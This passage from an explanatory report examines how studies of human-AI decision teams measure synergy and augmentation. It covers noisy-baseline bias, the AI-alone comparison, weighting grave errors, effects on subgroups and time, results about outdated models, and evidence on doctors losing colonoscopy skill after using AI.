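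Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their test applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions:

| Did participants have enough information to find the best response? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| Unclear from the paper | 4 |

Only 10 of the 39 studies met the standard in at least one condition. Only 7 analysed participants' answers with the same scoring rule that set their pay, and at least 14 paid a flat rate. Some researchers also told participants how accurate the AI had been on earlier cases, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

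A study that fails this test can still show whether AI made people more or less accurate, as long as the researchers randomly assigned who got it. The criticism therefore only slightly weakens the evidence for augmentation gains. It is a bigger problem for claims that people relied on AI badly, because participants who knew little about the AI may have made reasonable guesses that happened to be wrong.

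One could object that workers often lack this information too, so an experiment that withholds it may be more realistic. Hullman and colleagues reply that people at work have their own goals and experience, which vague instructions don't reproduce. Although a wrong decision does the employer the same harm whether the employee reasoned badly or was poorly informed, the employer needs to know which happened, because training won't fix a lack of information.

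The chest X-ray experiment comes closer to the standard than most. Agarwal's team gave the radiologists example predictions and compared their assessments with those that correct updating would produce, rather than with perfect accuracy, so they could trace the harm to a particular mistake. Telling participants the outcomes can help supply missing information, but the best response then changes as they learn, and researchers have to allow for that.

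### The higher of two noisy scores

To test for synergy, researchers usually compare the team's score with the higher of the unaided person's and the AI's. This makes the standard slightly too high, because each measured score contains some random error, and the higher one is more likely to have been raised by it.

Suppose the person and the AI would both score 80 in the long run, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points, about what one would expect from 180 yes-or-no answers. The higher of the two measured scores will average 80 + 3 ÷ √π, or about 81.7. A team that truly scores 81 is 1 point better than either member but will appear, on average, to be 0.7 points worse than the higher-scoring one.

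The bias shrinks quickly when one side is clearly better, because luck then rarely changes which score is higher:

| True gap between person and AI (points) | Average overstatement of the baseline (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | Almost 0 |

This bias is also smaller if the person and the AI answer the same cases, because an unusually easy set raises both scores. Guo and colleagues' rational baseline has the same bias, because they too take the higher of two averages from the data.

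This bias matters most when the person and the AI are evenly matched, which is also when synergy is easiest to achieve. Bansal's team found synergy despite it. But the bias can't explain much of the average shortfall in the pooled studies. If each average comes from 100 independent observations, the bias is at most about 0.06 in Hedges' g, while the shortfall in the 2024 meta-analysis is 0.23.

Researchers can avoid overstating the baseline by running a pilot study to decide whether people or the AI perform better alone, then using only that side's score in the main experiment as the baseline. If they choose the wrong side, the baseline will be slightly too low, so the pilot needs to be reasonably large.

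### Adding the AI-alone comparison

Many studies have no AI-alone score, as the small number of synergy estimates in *AutoAnalysis* shows. For decision tasks, researchers can easily fix this by running the system on the same cases, without recruiting anyone. Ferrario and colleagues point out that measuring synergy also requires a record of the person's own answer, the AI's answer, the joint answer and how the person and the AI interacted. An employer's records may contain only the joint answer.

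With chatbots, the AI-alone score depends on who writes the prompts, so it would be useful to report one score with an expert's prompts, as in Goh's trial, and another with the participants' own. The difference between them would show how much participants lose by prompting badly. Comparing the score from participants' own prompts with the team's score would show how much they gain or lose by how they use the answers.

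In courts and child welfare, selective labels also hide some of the right answers, so even a complete record of everyone's decisions may not be enough to score them.

### Choosing what to count

Average accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, the AI alone makes 50 mistakes, 5 of them grave, while a person working with the AI makes 60, 1 of them grave. If a grave mistake is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the AI's mistakes do 545 units of harm and the team's do 159, so the team is preferable even though it is less accurate.

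This is the best argument for keeping a person involved when the AI is more accurate on average, but few experiments are large enough to test it. If researchers see no grave mistakes in 300 cases, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. Planting errors, as in the mammogram experiment, shows whether people catch that kind of mistake, but not how often the AI would make it or how many new mistakes people would introduce elsewhere.

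A good average can also hide harm to some groups, as Ferrario and colleagues warn. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 patients, in which the AI is better than the unaided doctor for both groups:

| | AI alone (% right) | Doctor with AI (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (900 patients) | 88 | 90 |
| Group B (100 patients) | 80 | 70 |
| *All patients* | *87.2* | *88.0* |

By the usual definition this is synergy, though patients in group B would be much better off with the AI alone.

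Time also matters. Ferrario and colleagues object that a tiny gain from a long, tiring process counts as synergy just as much as a large, easy one. Suppose a reviewer gets 80 per cent of cases right at 4 minutes each without AI, and 84 per cent right at 5 minutes each with it. In an hour, the reviewer makes 12 right decisions without AI and about 10 with it. If the office has to decide every case anyway, the extra accuracy may be worth the time. If it has a backlog it will never clear, the AI makes things worse.

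Studies that report both accuracy and time let readers judge whether AI improved performance. The law students who reviewed default judgments were faster and more accurate with AI, so using it was better regardless of how an office weighs speed against accuracy. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment took slightly longer with AI and were no more accurate, so using it was worse for them.

### Results about replaced models

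Researchers often publish results about models that few people still use. Agarwal's chest X-ray paper appeared in 2026 but tested a 2019 system, and the experiment with consultants appeared in a journal about two and a half years after its working paper. Ferrario and colleagues note that the usual definition of synergy doesn't address whether a result will hold after the AI is updated or people change how they use it.

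The 100-case example suggests how results might change if people's habits stayed the same. Suppose a new version of the AI scores 90 instead of 80, while the person still scores 70 and they still disagree on 30 cases. The AI is now right in 25 of the disagreements and the person in 5. Someone who follows the AI in 20 of them at random would score:

| | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 90 |
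| Person with AI | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Augmentation gain | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Shortfall compared with AI alone | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Both the gain and the shortfall double, even though the person uses the AI exactly as before. Older studies may therefore understate both for current models. In practice, people may follow a better AI more often, which would reduce the shortfall, or they may check it less carefully.

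Researchers can easily measure how a new model performs alone if they have saved their test cases and kept them private, as with the vignettes in Goh's trial. To find out how people would respond to the new model, they have to run the experiment again.

### Unaided skill after using AI

The unaided person's score can change too, because using AI may affect how well people work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

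Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

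| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of colonoscopies | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate (%) | 28.4 | 22.4 |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after AI was introduced. The fall in the number of adenomas per colonoscopy was not statistically significant, and doctors found just as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind.

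The study was not randomised, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal changes or longer-term trends might be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also advised caution about concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

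A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The share in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres was:

| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
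|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they were using AI. Once the AI was taken away, neither group was significantly better or worse than before.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise enough to allow a fall of about 5 percentage points, almost as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also did not count growths smaller than 5 millimetres, so they could have missed a decline in finding those. Inexperienced doctors would normally improve with practice, so the lack of a lasting change might mean that AI had slowed their learning. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed, too few to settle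 the question.

AI may even teach lasting skills. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues reassuring on this point. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though they compared only six doctors. The evidence that AI erodes skill in colonoscopy is therefore suggestive at best, and the effect may depend on whether a doctor is still learning.

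If skills decline, comparing people with and without AI after they have become used to it will exaggerate the benefit. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before they start using AI. A year later they find them in 28 per cent with AI and 22 per cent without it. A trial in that year would show a gain of 6 percentage points, although patients are no better off than before. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If unaided detection had already fallen in some of those trials, the improvement over the rate before AI would be smaller.

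A loss of skill would also make synergy harder to achieve. In the 100-case example, all of the possible 4-point gain comes from the 12 disagreements in which the person is confident and usually right. If the person gets worse at those cases, they have less to add to the AI, no matter how well they choose when to follow it.

To detect such changes, researchers need to test how people perform without AI, both before they start using it and again later, and compare them with colleagues who never used it. This will become harder as AI spreads, because fewer such colleagues will remain, and METR has already found developers who refuse to work without it.
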